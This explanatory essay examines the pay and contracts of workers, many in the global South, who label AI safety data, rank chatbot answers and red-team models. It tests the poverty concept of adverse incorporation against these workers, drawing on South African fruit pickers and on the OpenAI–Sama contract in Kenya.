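# Adverse incorporation and the low-paid workers who label AI safety data

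## What feedback workers do and who employs them

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge what the chatbots write. A worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, marks an answer as dangerous, or writes the answer the model should have given. The company then trains the model on those judgements. Part of this work makes models safer by training them to refuse requests for help with things like violence or fraud. Some of these workers live in the global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and many of them earn little.

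Research on chronic poverty, meaning absolute poverty that lasts for many years, suggests one reason why the workers who label AI safety data stay in low-paid work. A market can keep people poor while including them, if the terms limit their chances of building up assets and security. This is called adverse incorporation. A more familiar explanation is that the AI economy has left poor countries out, which implies that more jobs of this kind would help. Whether adverse incorporation describes these workers depends on what they produce, who pays them, on what kind of contract and in which countries. Some of these facts are well documented, and others are close to unknown.

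### How one choice trains a model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to read the messages on a former partner's phone without her finding out. The model generates two answers, one that declines and explains why and one that gives instructions. An annotator, a person paid to label data or give human feedback, reads both alongside written guidelines and picks the refusal. Human feedback includes such rankings, as well as ratings, corrections and written examples, that a developer uses to train a model's behaviour.

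In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) breaks the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, annotators rank the chatbot's answers. Where several people have judged the same answer, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores any possible answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

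The mathematics sits in the reward model. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documentation of six families of language models and found that the early projects trained their reward models with a formula that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the formula turns the two scores into a probability that a person will prefer A:

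P(A preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1.2, perhaps because B is longer and more detailed. The formula then gives a 27% chance that a person prefers A. But the annotator preferred A. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice, which is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. To reduce this penalty, training nudges A's score up and B's down. If the two scores eventually swap, the probability rises to 73% and the penalty falls to about 0.31.

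One annotator's click has little effect by itself. Chalkidis puts early projects at 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons and some later ones at millions. From that many comparisons, the reward model learns, for example, that answers that help one person spy on another get low scores, and it applies that pattern to requests no annotator saw.

Then the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to an earlier version of itself, to stop it from producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly. Several later projects skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using Direct Preference Optimization. With either method, the annotator is paid once for a few minutes' reading, but their choice keeps shaping answers for as long as the developer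 uses the model.

In some of the projects that Chalkidis examined, annotators chose between A and B and also recorded how much better the winning answer was, or rewrote it to improve it. In a few early projects, annotators were told to put harmlessness above helpfulness. Under that instruction, A wins in the phone example, even though B is plainly more helpful to the person who asked.

### Labelling, writing and red-teaming

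Comparison is one of several tasks annotators do. They also read passages and tag what is wrong with each, which supplies examples for filters, the separate programs developers run to catch harmful text before it reaches a user or enters the training data. The best-known case comes from Kenya. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) recounts an investigation by *Time* magazine into Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company whose Kenyan employees reviewed and classified disturbing content to train ChatGPT's systems.

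The daily work of labeling toxic text is a lot like content moderation, where workers decide whether a post may stay on a social media site. The two jobs have different purposes, but these overlap because platforms also use moderators' decisions to train automatic detection systems. Evidence about moderators therefore applies fairly directly to people who label toxic text. It applies much less to people who compare chatbot answers, because many of those answers are pleasant to read.

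Annotators also write answers for the model to imitate. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a former content marketer whom it calls Katya. She took work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then checked the result. The project stopped without warning after her second day. Her next project was to rate conversations between a chatbot and real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The feature does not describe either project as safety work.

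Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the fault. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all adopted it. The work is mostly conversation. The red-teamer plays someone with bad intentions, keeps the exchange going, and records any harmful output and how serious it was. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats this interaction as the distinctive hazard of the work. Unlike a content moderator, who reads what strangers have written, a red-teamer helps produce the harmful text. The paper recommends that red-teamers deliberately step out of the role after each session, and that employers make the jobs less precarious.

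The people who do this work hold very different positions. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists salaried staff inside AI companies (who may not be free to refuse a request), small specialist vendors, hackers and volunteers. It also describes an early Anthropic project in which several hundred untrained crowdworkers were told to "make the AI behave badly". Each worker both provoked the model and labelled how harmful its replies were.

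Red-teaming and labelling overlap in other workplaces too. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), some red-teamers described long stretches of labelling graphic or pornographic material for model training. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee reported that red-teaming against pornographic content had gradually passed to the women on the team after a manager said it could harm the men's health.

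Of these tasks, red-teaming nearly always produces safety data. Labelling toxic text does when the labels train an AI model's filter, and writing answers does when they show the model how to handle a dangerous or delicate request. A comparison counts only if harm is one of the things the annotator is judging, as in the choice between the two answers about the phone, but not in a choice between two explanations of how to poach an egg. Drawing boxes around pedestrians in street photographs, a common task in the wider labelling industry, may well make a driverless car safer, but it is not human feedback on a model's behaviour. One annotator can do several of these tasks in a week, and studies of the workforce rarely separate them.

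### Whose judgement the worker supplies

When the annotator picks answer A, whose opinion has the developer bought? Coyne distinguishes three possibilities and argues that developers often run them together.

In what Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case themselves. Annotators do good work when their answers match what the designers would have said, and the designers may overrule a mismatch without further consideration. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". The researchers screened applicants partly on agreement with their own rankings, and counted agreement below 75% against a candidate.

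When an annotator's judgement is used as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to believe something they did not already know, whether about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about what a community thinks (would people find this joke offensive?). Anthropic's 2022 work on human feedback fits this description better. Its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not drop people for disagreeing, hoping that a varied crowd would be wise in aggregate.

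Annotators with authority settle a question because of who they are, roughly as a jury does, and the developer has a reason to comply even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has this authority. A group might acquire it if the group were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agreed to give its verdicts that weight. Coyne's examples come from research on how to weigh the labels of different social groups.

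In the phone example, an annotator might see nothing wrong with answer B. Under extension, she has made a mistake, and she will lose her job if she makes enough of them. If the developer wants evidence, her dissent is data on what some people find acceptable. If she sits on a panel with authority, it counts as a vote.

Ordinary practice in the wider annotation industry looks closest to extension. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) notes that small groups of researchers and practitioners write the categories and instructions, which are then treated as correct more or less by default. Coyne warns that when developers advertise independent human judgement but keep the power to overrule it, responsibility for a harmful output can appear to shift towards annotators who never controlled the result.

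Coyne does not discuss wages, but the distinction plausibly affects them. Someone hired to reproduce another person's judgement tends to be easier to replace than someone hired for knowledge the buyer lacks. This gives some reason to expect annotators doing extension work to have little bargaining power, although skill at matching the designers' judgement could itself be scarce.

### The chain from developer to worker

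Annotators seldom work for the company whose model they train. They usually work through a vendor, a firm that supplies their work to AI developers. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva searched public records for the vendors of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Together, the five companies used at least 30. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The count covers data work of every kind and is probably too low, because it includes only vendors that could be found in public records.

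Vendors come in two main kinds. Outsourcing companies, such as Sama and TELUS Digital, grew out of the business of running call centres and back offices for other firms. They typically employ or contract workers directly and pay them a wage. Online platforms, such as Clickworker and Scale AI's Remotasks, offer tasks to a large pool of remote workers. They treat these workers as independent contractors and pay by the task, often only after the client has approved the result. Pidoux and colleagues distinguish the two kinds particularly by how they supervise workers: outsourcing companies use human managers, while platforms use algorithmic management, in which software does much of a manager's work.

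Most data work seems to go through platforms. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) finds that few data workers are formal employees and that most work through platforms that dispute whether labour law applies to them. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) likewise reports that companies, call centres and start-ups recruit some workers there, but most work through platforms as independent "work providers". Jobs at outsourcing firms are not necessarily better. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* calls conditions at conventional firms bleak as well, and many of the African workers whom Pidoux and colleagues surveyed, including moderators, were on short-term contracts.

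The two kinds also overlap. Silva classes Appen as an outsourcing company, while *Data Work in Egypt* lists it as a platform. Silva counts Mercor as a platform, but Katya found it through an advertisement offering an hourly rate, and the job came with a background check, monitoring software on her computer and supervisors in a group chat. Some chains have an extra layer of companies. Microsoft hosts a crowdwork system called UHRS, which connects to vendors such as Appen and Clickworker, so an annotator may have an account with one company, work on another's task screen and have no contract with either that a labour court would recognise as employment.

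Workers often do not know which company will use their labels. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites an investigation which found that Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned the platform, or whose models their labels would train. This makes it hard for workers to know where to complain. According to Silva, when data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have responded that the vendor is the employer.

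### Where the work happens

Writing about annotation in general, Gao and colleagues say that developers in the global North usually outsource it to low-income countries. Nearly all of the 30 vendors in Silva's count have headquarters in the North, 20 of them in the United States, while much of the work is done in the South, where wages tend to be lower and legal protections weaker. Pidoux and colleagues traced data labour, including moderation, to 43 African countries.

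Data work is also common in rich countries, and its terms can be poor there too. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, produced with the advocacy group TechEquity, reports low wages, unpaid training time and dead-end jobs among data workers in the United States. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-credentialled tier of AI trainers made up of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees. According to 凤凰网, Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The American cases are hard to explain by geography alone, but location still seems to matter. Silva reports that a survey of crowdworkers by Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, found substantially worse conditions in the South than in the North, even for the same tasks and the same client.

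There appears to be no published figure for how much safety feedback, or how much red-teaming, comes from the global South. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from a few early projects, which Chalkidis found had described their annotators, in groups of roughly 30 to 40 people. One group lived in the United States, and most of another lived either there or in Southeast Asia. For recent models, the same kind of documents give no information about annotators. Some don't make clear whether the developer still uses human-collected data, now that AI-generated feedback has replaced some of it.

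Developers could disclose what feedback workers do and who employs them, but mostly they have chosen not to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. One of its twelve questions about how a company acquires its data covers where its data labourers are, how it pays them and what protections they have. The average score across the twelve questions was 31%. Anthropic scored 25% and OpenAI 8%, or one question out of twelve. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero, so they cannot have answered the question about workers. IBM satisfied all twelve, which suggests that secrecy here is more a choice than a technical necessity.

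Academic research has not filled this gap. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines how strain on annotators might distort their rankings, acknowledges that direct evidence on preference ranking remains limited and draws instead on content moderation and related annotation work. The literature on red-teaming describes crowdworkers and specialist vendors but does not report how many of them work in the South. The case of Sama's Kenyan employees shows that safety labelling has taken place there, under conditions bad enough to attract news coverage, but not whether those conditions were typical. Broader evidence comes mostly from annotators in general and from moderators, and it applies to safety feedback only to the extent that the tasks, contracts and vendors are the same.

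## What adverse incorporation means

Some people fall below the poverty line after a bad harvest or a lost job and later climb back above it. The Chronic Poverty Research Centre's *Adverse incorporation and social inclusion* (2008), a summary from a research programme funded by the British government, uses the term chronic poverty only for people who are always or usually below the line. The line is usually based on income or spending, but it can also be based on a wider measure of deprivation.

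A person can therefore be low-paid without being chronically poor. For example, a graduate in Nairobi might rank chatbot answers for eight months at a poor wage while living with her parents, then get a job in a bank. She would never have been chronically poor, despite the bad job. To show that a kind of work keeps people poor, a researcher needs to know not only the hourly rate but also how the workers' households live, and for how many years.

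### Left behind, or included on bad terms

In *Unfree labour and adverse incorporation in global production networks*, Phillips (2011) contrasts two accounts of why poverty lasts. On the residual view, people are poor because development has not reached them, and the remedy is to bring them markets and jobs. Phillips finds this assumption in mainstream poverty policy, including the World Bank's. On the relational view, development can itself produce poverty, because some participants have much more power than others. More development of the same kind may therefore leave the poor no better off.

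The two views can lead to very different explanations of the same facts. According to the Chronic Poverty Research Centre, Ugandan policy debates tend to take the residual view, treating the north of the country as a region that progress left behind and partly blaming northerners' supposed taste for drink and violence. A relational account of the West Nile area, in the north-west, begins much earlier, with colonial wars that cut a prosperous group in half. Traditional hunting became illegal, and the area stayed isolated from outside markets. Men lost much of their customary work, and drinking filled some of the gap. This account treats drinking as largely a result of the region's poverty rather than a cause.

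In the 1990s the residual view often appeared as the idea of social exclusion, a condition in which a society shuts some people wholly or partly out of its institutions and markets. Du Toit, in *‘Social Exclusion’ Discourse and Chronic Poverty*, traces the term to French social policy in the 1970s, where it described people whom social insurance did not protect, such as disabled people, drug users and single parents. By the end of the 1990s, European researchers were confidently applying it to Africa, Asia and Latin America. But the term had first described a minority in a rich country. It fits awkwardly in many poor countries, where the poor are most of the population, because it is odd to describe most of a society as shut out of it.

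Du Toit agrees that poverty stops people from taking a full part in their society and that the word "exclusion" draws attention to this, but objects to using exclusion, an effect of poverty, to explain it. If people are poor because the market shuts them out, the remedy seems obvious, which is to let them in. But this assumes that the market would treat them well once they were inside.

For reasons like these, Colin Murray in 2001 and Sarah Bracking in 2003 preferred to write about "adverse" or "passive" incorporation. Geof Wood's papers of 2000 and 2003 were part of the same shift in attention from whether people take part in an economy to the terms on which they do. People can be adversely incorporated into a state or other institution as well as a market.

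Sam Hickey and Andries du Toit brought the ideas of exclusion and adverse incorporation together in 2007. In their account, the poor include both people whom markets have left out and people whom relations of production, property and power put at a disadvantage. They kept the idea of exclusion because the two processes reinforce each other. When employers in one trade refuse to hire people of a certain caste or people without papers, those people have to take what another trade offers. Losing an economic role they once held, which some writers call abjection, can have the same effect. A person can therefore suffer exclusion and adverse incorporation at once, and the exclusion often explains why the terms of their work are so bad.

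Hickey and du Toit also warned against treating adverse incorporation as merely a clumsier word for exploitation. In a case from Nepal, which the Chronic Poverty Research Centre takes from the researcher Masaki, landless squatters pressed their claims as citizens. Citizenship gave them some leverage, but it also obliged them to conform to social norms that had put them at a disadvantage. They were included on poor terms, though no employer was profiting from their labour.

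The difference between exclusion and bad inclusion matters for policy, although Arjan de Haan, who had done much to promote social exclusion as a concept for poor countries, suggested to du Toit that it was hair-splitting. If the terms of their jobs explain why annotators in the South are poor, more jobs on the same terms will help much less than the exclusion view implies, and could simply increase the number of people whose prospects those terms limit.

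### Security now, prospects later

Wood argued that poor households accept work that keeps them poor because they need security and have few places to get it. When neither wages nor the state will support a family through an illness or a failed crop, it makes sense to depend on somebody more powerful who will lend money or find work. In return, the family takes on obligations that leave it little chance of saving, learning a trade or getting free of the patron. Wood called this a "Faustian bargain", in which the household gives up long-term prospects for short-term safety. The household may be right to accept it, because a family with no food this week cannot wait two years for a training course to raise its income.

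David Mosse doubted that the bargain was usually this good. In work quoted at length by the Chronic Poverty Research Centre, he described migrant labourers from the Bhil, a tribal people of western India, who leave their villages in the lean season to work on urban building sites. Gang leaders recruit them, negotiate with the contractors and arrange cash advances. The migrants get some protection, shelter at the site and a better chance of steady work. But even full wages are well below the legal minimum, and the work is irregular. Contractors also often pay late or hold wages back, especially near the end of the season, when the migrants must go home to plant their fields and cannot stay to argue. Mosse concluded that such a bargain often involves no choice and brings no security, which makes it closer to a Hobson's choice, in which people take what is offered or get nothing.

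If Wood is right about a group of workers, the work should give them some security, such as credit, a steady income or help in a crisis, and a reform that broke the tie without replacing it could leave them worse off. If Mosse's objection holds instead, their lives should be about as insecure with the work as without it, and they stay only because nobody offers them anything better.

### The fruit pickers of Ceres

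*Forgotten by the highway* (du Toit, 2004) describes a couple whose situation had something of both. They lived in Ceres, a fruit-growing district about 160 kilometres north-east of Cape Town. Katriena Sym had picked fruit and pruned trees for most of her life, until her eyesight failed. Her partner Isak worked on a nearby farm for a notional R150 to R200 a week, roughly 25 to 33 US dollars at the time. The supermarket in town was cheaper than the farm's own shop, but only the farm shop gave credit, so they bought their food there. Most of his wage went to repaying the debt. In a good week he brought home R50, and in some weeks nothing. They could hardly have managed without the credit, but it left them with no cash to shop anywhere else.

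Ceres was an unlikely place to look for lasting poverty, since by 1998 it grew almost 60% of South Africa's pears and about 20,000 people worked on its farms. Earlier research had mostly followed permanent workers who lived on the farms. Du Toit's team instead surveyed four poor neighbourhoods off the farms, which they chose with the help of local organisations and officials. The survey covered the income, spending, assets, jobs and health of 1,346 adults in about 540 households. The team then interviewed some households at length, and du Toit also drew on fieldwork in the district since 1998, including periods working alongside the pickers.

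The households had very little besides their labour. Only 11% had access to land for a food garden, 96% owned no livestock, and wages made up 80% of the average income. Yet only 26% of household members had a stable, permanent job, and a quarter of households lived entirely on seasonal or temporary work. The official poverty line was R352 a month, and 65.2% of households fell below it. Du Toit's journal article on the same research uses a higher line, of about R560 for each adult or equivalent, and puts 82% of households below it.

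Hunger followed the harvest. In March, when picking was at its height, 132 households went short of food. In July, in the southern winter, 303 did. The four neighbourhoods also differed from one another, as these figures from du Toit show:

| Neighbourhood | Average monthly income per adult equivalent | Households short of food at some time in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Bella Vista (low-cost housing) | R290 | 82% |
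| Nduli hostels | R255 | 77% |
| Nduli Mooiblom (shacks) | R205 | 76% |
| Op die Berg (farm village) | R498 | 53% |

Op die Berg did best. Many of its residents still held permanent jobs with the farmers who had settled them there, and local development workers thought that others got food from relatives on the farms. Bella Vista's residents had higher incomes than those in either part of Nduli but reported slightly more hunger. Du Toit thinks this may come from their heavier dependence on seasonal work or from the municipal charges they had to pay. The comparison is imperfect because the neighbourhoods differ in other ways, but their residents live in the same district and depend on the same industry, and those with steadier work seem to have eaten better.

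A fruit farm needs many skilled workers for a few months and far fewer for the rest of the year, bad weather can upset its plans, and someone has to bear the cost of the idle months. Under the old system, which grew out of slavery, white farmers controlled much of black workers' lives but gave them housing on the farm and some food through the winter. During the 1990s the government extended labour law to farms and removed the marketing board that had shielded farmers from risk, while supermarkets pushed them to lower their prices. Many farmers responded by cutting permanent jobs. Between two surveys of deciduous fruit farms, in 1995 and 2000, permanent jobs fell by 58%, from 1.34 to 0.56 per hectare, while seasonal jobs rose from 0.59 to 1.12. The total number of jobs per hectare fell by only about 13%.

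Farmers also began to hire through labour contractors. On one farm du Toit visited, the owner agreed a price per bin of fruit with a contractor, who had to cover the pickers' wages, his own costs and his profit from it. The contractor also took charge of the farm's remaining permanent workers during the season. The owner billed him for those workers' housing and retirement fund, so in effect the seasonal pickers helped pay for the permanent workers' benefits.

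Du Toit concluded from this that the poverty in Ceres came from the way the labour market included its workers, and that it makes little sense to describe the poor there as excluded from that market or the market as having failed. It was working fairly well for the farmers, because it supplied cheap labour when they needed it and moved much of the risk of a bad week or a long winter onto other people.

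A sceptic could read the same survey as evidence of exclusion. Almost 39% of adults under 65 had no paid work, and households named employment as their most pressing need more than twice as often as housing, the next most common answer. The economists Nicoli Nattrass and Jeremy Seekings, whose work du Toit discusses, argued that South African labour regulation protected people who already had decent jobs and discouraged firms from hiring anyone else. Their remedy was more jobs for the people excluded. Du Toit argues that winter unemployment is part of how a seasonal market works, since the farms depend on people being free to come when the fruit ripens. This is persuasive for seasonal workers, but less so for the almost 20% of households in which no adult had paid work.

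The survey also recorded only about one year of income, and it did not follow households over time or compare them with similar people who had never worked in fruit. Du Toit's claims that the poverty is long-lasting and that the terms of work sustain it therefore rest on the interviews and the district's history. That history is well documented, but it is not the same kind of evidence as data that follow the same families over several years.

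Du Toit recommends policy that reduces poor households' dependence and gives them more power over the terms of their incorporation. He is tempted to say that they need less incorporation, but most of them have no land to go back to, so even he does not think the answer is simply to pull out of the market.

### How poverty and exploitation feed each other

Phillips turned this kind of account into a general mechanism centred on exploitation, which she defines as a worker's "substantial exclusion" from the value that she creates. In other words, the worker takes part in the market, but most of the value of her work goes to someone else.

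Phillips describes the dynamics of adverse incorporation as "circular in nature". Poor people have to cover this month's rent and food before anything else, so they cannot hold out for a better offer. Because many people are in that position, each worker is easy to replace, and an employer can offer little. Low and irregular pay leaves nothing to save, so when the job ends the worker is as poor as before and has to accept the next bad offer.

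Whether a family stays in this circle depends on how much it can save in the good months. Suppose it needs 1,000 a month to live, and earns 1,100 a month for eight months and 700 a month for the other four. It saves 800 in the good months and falls short by 1,200 in the bad ones, so it ends the year 400 in debt. If the lender is also the employer, as at Isak's farm shop, the family starts the next season owing work to the person who sets its wage. If the good months paid 1,300 instead, the family would save 2,400, use 1,200 of it in the bad months, and end the year with 1,200. That would break the circle, even if the job were just as seasonal and the employer still kept most of the value, because the family could turn down a bad offer the next year or pay for a course.

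In adverse incorporation, poverty leads people to accept exploitative work, and the exploitation then keeps them poor. Each of these links needs its own evidence, because either can be absent. People who are not poor sometimes accept exploitative work because they want experience or like the hours, and exploited workers may still earn enough to save and move on.

This makes the theory harder to test than it looks. If poor people are the ones who take bad jobs, a survey of any bad job will find many poor workers, whether or not the job helped keep them poor. A job that slowly lifted its workers out of poverty could look much the same in a single survey as one that trapped them, as long as new poor workers kept arriving.

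Phillips accepts that work in global production networks, the chains of firms that make goods across several countries, can improve poor people's lives, but judges that it produces and reproduces poverty at least as often. Her fieldwork covers severe cases, forced labour in Brazilian farming and child labour in Delhi's garment trade, so it does not show how often ordinary jobs keep poor workers poor. The Chronic Poverty Research Centre adds that adverse incorporation does not cause all chronic poverty and can occur without anyone planning it.

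### The digital version

Heeks (2022), in *Digital inequality beyond the digital divide*, applied the idea of adverse incorporation to digital systems in the global South. Research on technology and inequality had long focused on the digital divide between people who had computers and the internet and people who did not. By the time Heeks wrote, most people in the South had a mobile phone and most had internet access, but he saw inequality growing among people who were online too. He defined adverse digital incorporation as inclusion in a digital system that lets a more advantaged group extract disproportionate value from the work or resources of a less advantaged one.

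Heeks needed a model to explain how this happens. Citing Kate Meagher's 2021 work, he complains that writing on adverse incorporation lacked a clear and systematic framework for applying the concept. He therefore collected the ideas that recurred in that literature, matched them with examples from research on digital development, and sorted the results into patterns, reasons for joining and underlying causes.

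The main pattern is exploitation, in roughly Phillips's sense. Heeks's example is South Africa's gig platforms, where some workers earned less than the minimum wage and almost all earned less than a living wage. Sometimes a system puts a price on something nobody used to trade, as when a social media company makes money from its users' photographs and opinions. Sometimes criminals take the value, as in phone scams. Harm can also be distributed unequally. Heeks calls this cost-shifting, and one of his cases is the content moderator who suffers trauma from viewing violent and pornographic images while the platform keeps the revenue.

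Powerful groups can also use data to control people or to take what a community shares. A system can make people "legible", meaning that a state or an employer can see what they are doing and so control them better. Heeks cites factory managers in China who required workers to own mobile phones, answer them outside working hours and let managers inspect their messages. Enclosure is the transfer of something a community shared into private or state hands. In Ecuador, a project with American government funding recorded what the Shuar people knew about hundreds of local plants and their medical uses. The information went into a closed database for large drug companies.

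In Heeks's model, people join such systems for three reasons. They may not know what they are joining, either because they were deceived or because they expected more income and less risk than they found, as gig workers in several African countries did. They may be compelled, like Indians who came to need Aadhaar, the national digital identity, to get public services. Or they may have no better option. Migrants in South Africa told researchers that they worked for gig platforms because the law, employers' prejudices or a lack of contacts kept them out of other jobs. Here exclusion from one part of the economy pushes people into a bad position in another, much as Hickey and du Toit had argued.

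Heeks argues that once people are incorporated, value is divided unequally because power is unequal. He breaks unequal power down into inequalities of design, resources, institutions and relations.

Inequality of design means that one side writes the rules of the system. Heeks gives the example of projects that make digital maps of poor neighbourhoods. Some send in outsiders to collect data for other people's use, while others have residents do the mapping and make sure they can use the result. Since both kinds exist, the technology does not require the unequal design. An annotation platform's rule that pay depends on the client's approval is also a design choice.

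Inequality of resources covers money, skills, contacts and information. The Shuar knew the plants but did not know what a drug company might pay for that knowledge, and they lacked the laboratories and connections to use it themselves. An annotator similarly lacks information if she does not know which company will use her labels or what that company pays the vendor.

Institutional inequality means that laws and customs favor the stronger side, or that protections are missing or unenforced. The gig workers Heeks describes could earn less than the minimum wage partly because no enforced rule covered them.

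Relational inequality means that one side needs the other more. A delivery driver who has borrowed money to buy a motorbike cannot easily leave a platform, while the platform can easily replace the driver from its queue of applicants. Drivers rarely have a union, so each deals with the company alone. Heeks cites evidence that the more workers depend on a platform, the more exploitation they put up with.

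The model is useful as a list of places to look. Heeks built it from cases that already seemed to fit, so it is weaker as evidence. He says the next step is to apply it to new cases. Annotation is one such case, and so a fair test, although his example of the moderators shows that similar work helped shape the model.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

Heeks also changed what the concept claims, while keeping nearly the same name. Du Toit and Phillips use adverse incorporation to help explain why people stay poor. For Heeks, a lack of benefit is "not the essence" of it. People may gain money, convenience or a livelihood from a digital system that incorporates them adversely. Their incorporation is adverse because another group takes a disproportionate share of the value, so inequality between the two groups grows.

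Suppose two women label toxic text for the same vendor at the same wage. One saves enough in three years to open a shop, and her family leaves poverty for good. The other spends everything she earns on rent and school fees, borrows between projects, and is as poor after three years as when she started. Heeks's term covers both women if the vendor and its client kept most of the value of their work, and could do so because neither woman had the power to bargain. But only the second woman's case supports du Toit and Phillips, who link adverse incorporation to lasting poverty.

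The concept has a strong form, in which inclusion reproduces poverty, and a weaker form, in which inclusion only needs to let one group extract disproportionate value from another. The weak form is much easier to establish, and may be too easy, because Heeks's definition gives no threshold for "disproportionate" and it is not obvious what the share should be in proportion to. It could be the hours each side puts in, the money each side risks, or what the same work would earn in a richer country. On a loose enough reading, a well-paid programmer at a very profitable company would qualify if the definition didn't also require her to belong to a less advantaged group. The strong form is an important and surprising claim about low-paid work, but establishing it requires evidence that few studies collect.

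What would the strong form need in order to be true of annotators? Neither du Toit nor Phillips offers a checklist. The four conditions below are a summary made here from their work and from Heeks and Mosse, and none of them should take the blame for it:

1. Value capture. Somebody else takes a substantial and disproportionate share of the value that the workers produce.
2. Constrained entry. The workers join because somebody misled them, because they could not refuse, or because they had no better option.
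3. Blocked advance. The terms of the work stop them from saving, gaining security or moving on to something better.
4. Reproduced poverty. Their households stay poor for years, and the terms of the work are part of the reason.

The weak form requires value capture and the inequality of power that makes it possible, while the strong form requires all four conditions. A group of workers can meet some conditions and not others. A laid-off journalist who rates chatbot answers, for example, may have taken the work because nothing better was available, yet be far from chronic poverty.

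Blocked advance is on the list separately from low pay because some low-paid jobs, such as apprenticeships, lead to better-paid ones. Mosse, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, described how members of one group can keep the better positions for themselves, which Tilly called opportunity hoarding, and how employers come to treat the division as natural. On the building sites of western India, Bhil labourers carried loads on their heads while people from other groups drove the vehicles and laid the bricks. According to the passage that the Chronic Poverty Research Centre quotes, a Bhil labourer had no chance of skilled or better-paid work even after 25 years. An annotator's job would block advance if years of good work led to no better post and taught no skills that another employer would pay for.

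Reproduced poverty is the hardest condition to show, partly because it depends on what one compares the job with. Suppose the poverty line is 100 dollars a month, and a woman who used to earn 60 dollars selling vegetables now earns 90 labelling text. She is better off than she would be without the job, which supports the residual view's case for more jobs like hers. But suppose also that the vendor could have paid her 120 dollars and stayed in business, and that she had no way to get it. Compared with the same job on better terms, her pay keeps her below the line. Both comparisons are sound, but the strong form rests on the second. It could therefore still hold if annotators earn more than they did before, but not if most of them are no longer poor after a few years.

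## How much of the value of their work the workers receive

Both the strong and the weak form of adverse incorporation require value capture. If annotators already receive roughly what their work is worth, their pay may still be too low to live on, but adverse incorporation can't be the reason.

People who complain that annotators get too little can mean several things. Suppose a developer pays a vendor $10 for an hour of labelling, and the vendor pays the worker $2. The labels from that hour raise the developer's earnings by $30, and the worker would need to earn $3 an hour over a normal working week to live decently in her city. The vendor gap is the $8 difference between the price the developer pays and the worker's wage. The developer gap is the $20 difference between what the labels are worth to the developer and what it paid for them. The living-wage gap is the $1 difference between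 what the worker needs and what she earns.

These gaps can move in different directions. If the developer bargains the vendor down to $5, the developer gap grows and the vendor gap shrinks as a result. The worker's share of the price rises from 20% to 40%, but she still earns $2.

### What OpenAI paid and what the labellers took home

Vendors rarely disclose what their clients pay. For one deal, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, worked out both what the client paid and what the workers earned. The article, written for *Time*, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four workers. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. About three dozen people did the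 work, split into one team per subject.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The quality analysts who checked their work could take home up to $2. The part of the price that did not reach the worker was therefore:

lowest-paid labeller: 1 − 1.32 / 12.50 = 89%

best-paid analyst: 1 − 2.00 / 12.50 = 84%

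Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. At that pace, OpenAI paid 45 to 75 cents for each passage, and a junior labeller received 5 to 8 cents of that. Sama said the target was 70 passages, which would mean OpenAI paid about $1.60 for each.

Part of the 84 to 89% was the workers' own income tax rather than profit, because the calculation compares an after-tax wage with a pre-tax price. A Sama spokesperson also told Perrigo that the $12.50 covered all the project's costs, including infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of analysts and team leaders who worked on nothing else. If so, each billed hour paid for more than one person's time. For example, if every five labellers shared an analyst on $2 an hour and a team leader on $3.74, the project's workers would have taken home about $2.47 for each billed hour, and the gap would fall to 80%. The rest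 would have gone to tax, offices, computers, counsellors, senior managers and any profit.

Sama also disputed the wage figures, saying workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but it declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. By Sama's own figures, 70 to 88% of the price did not reach the worker. The two sides therefore disagree much less about the size of the gap between price and pay than about whether it was fair.

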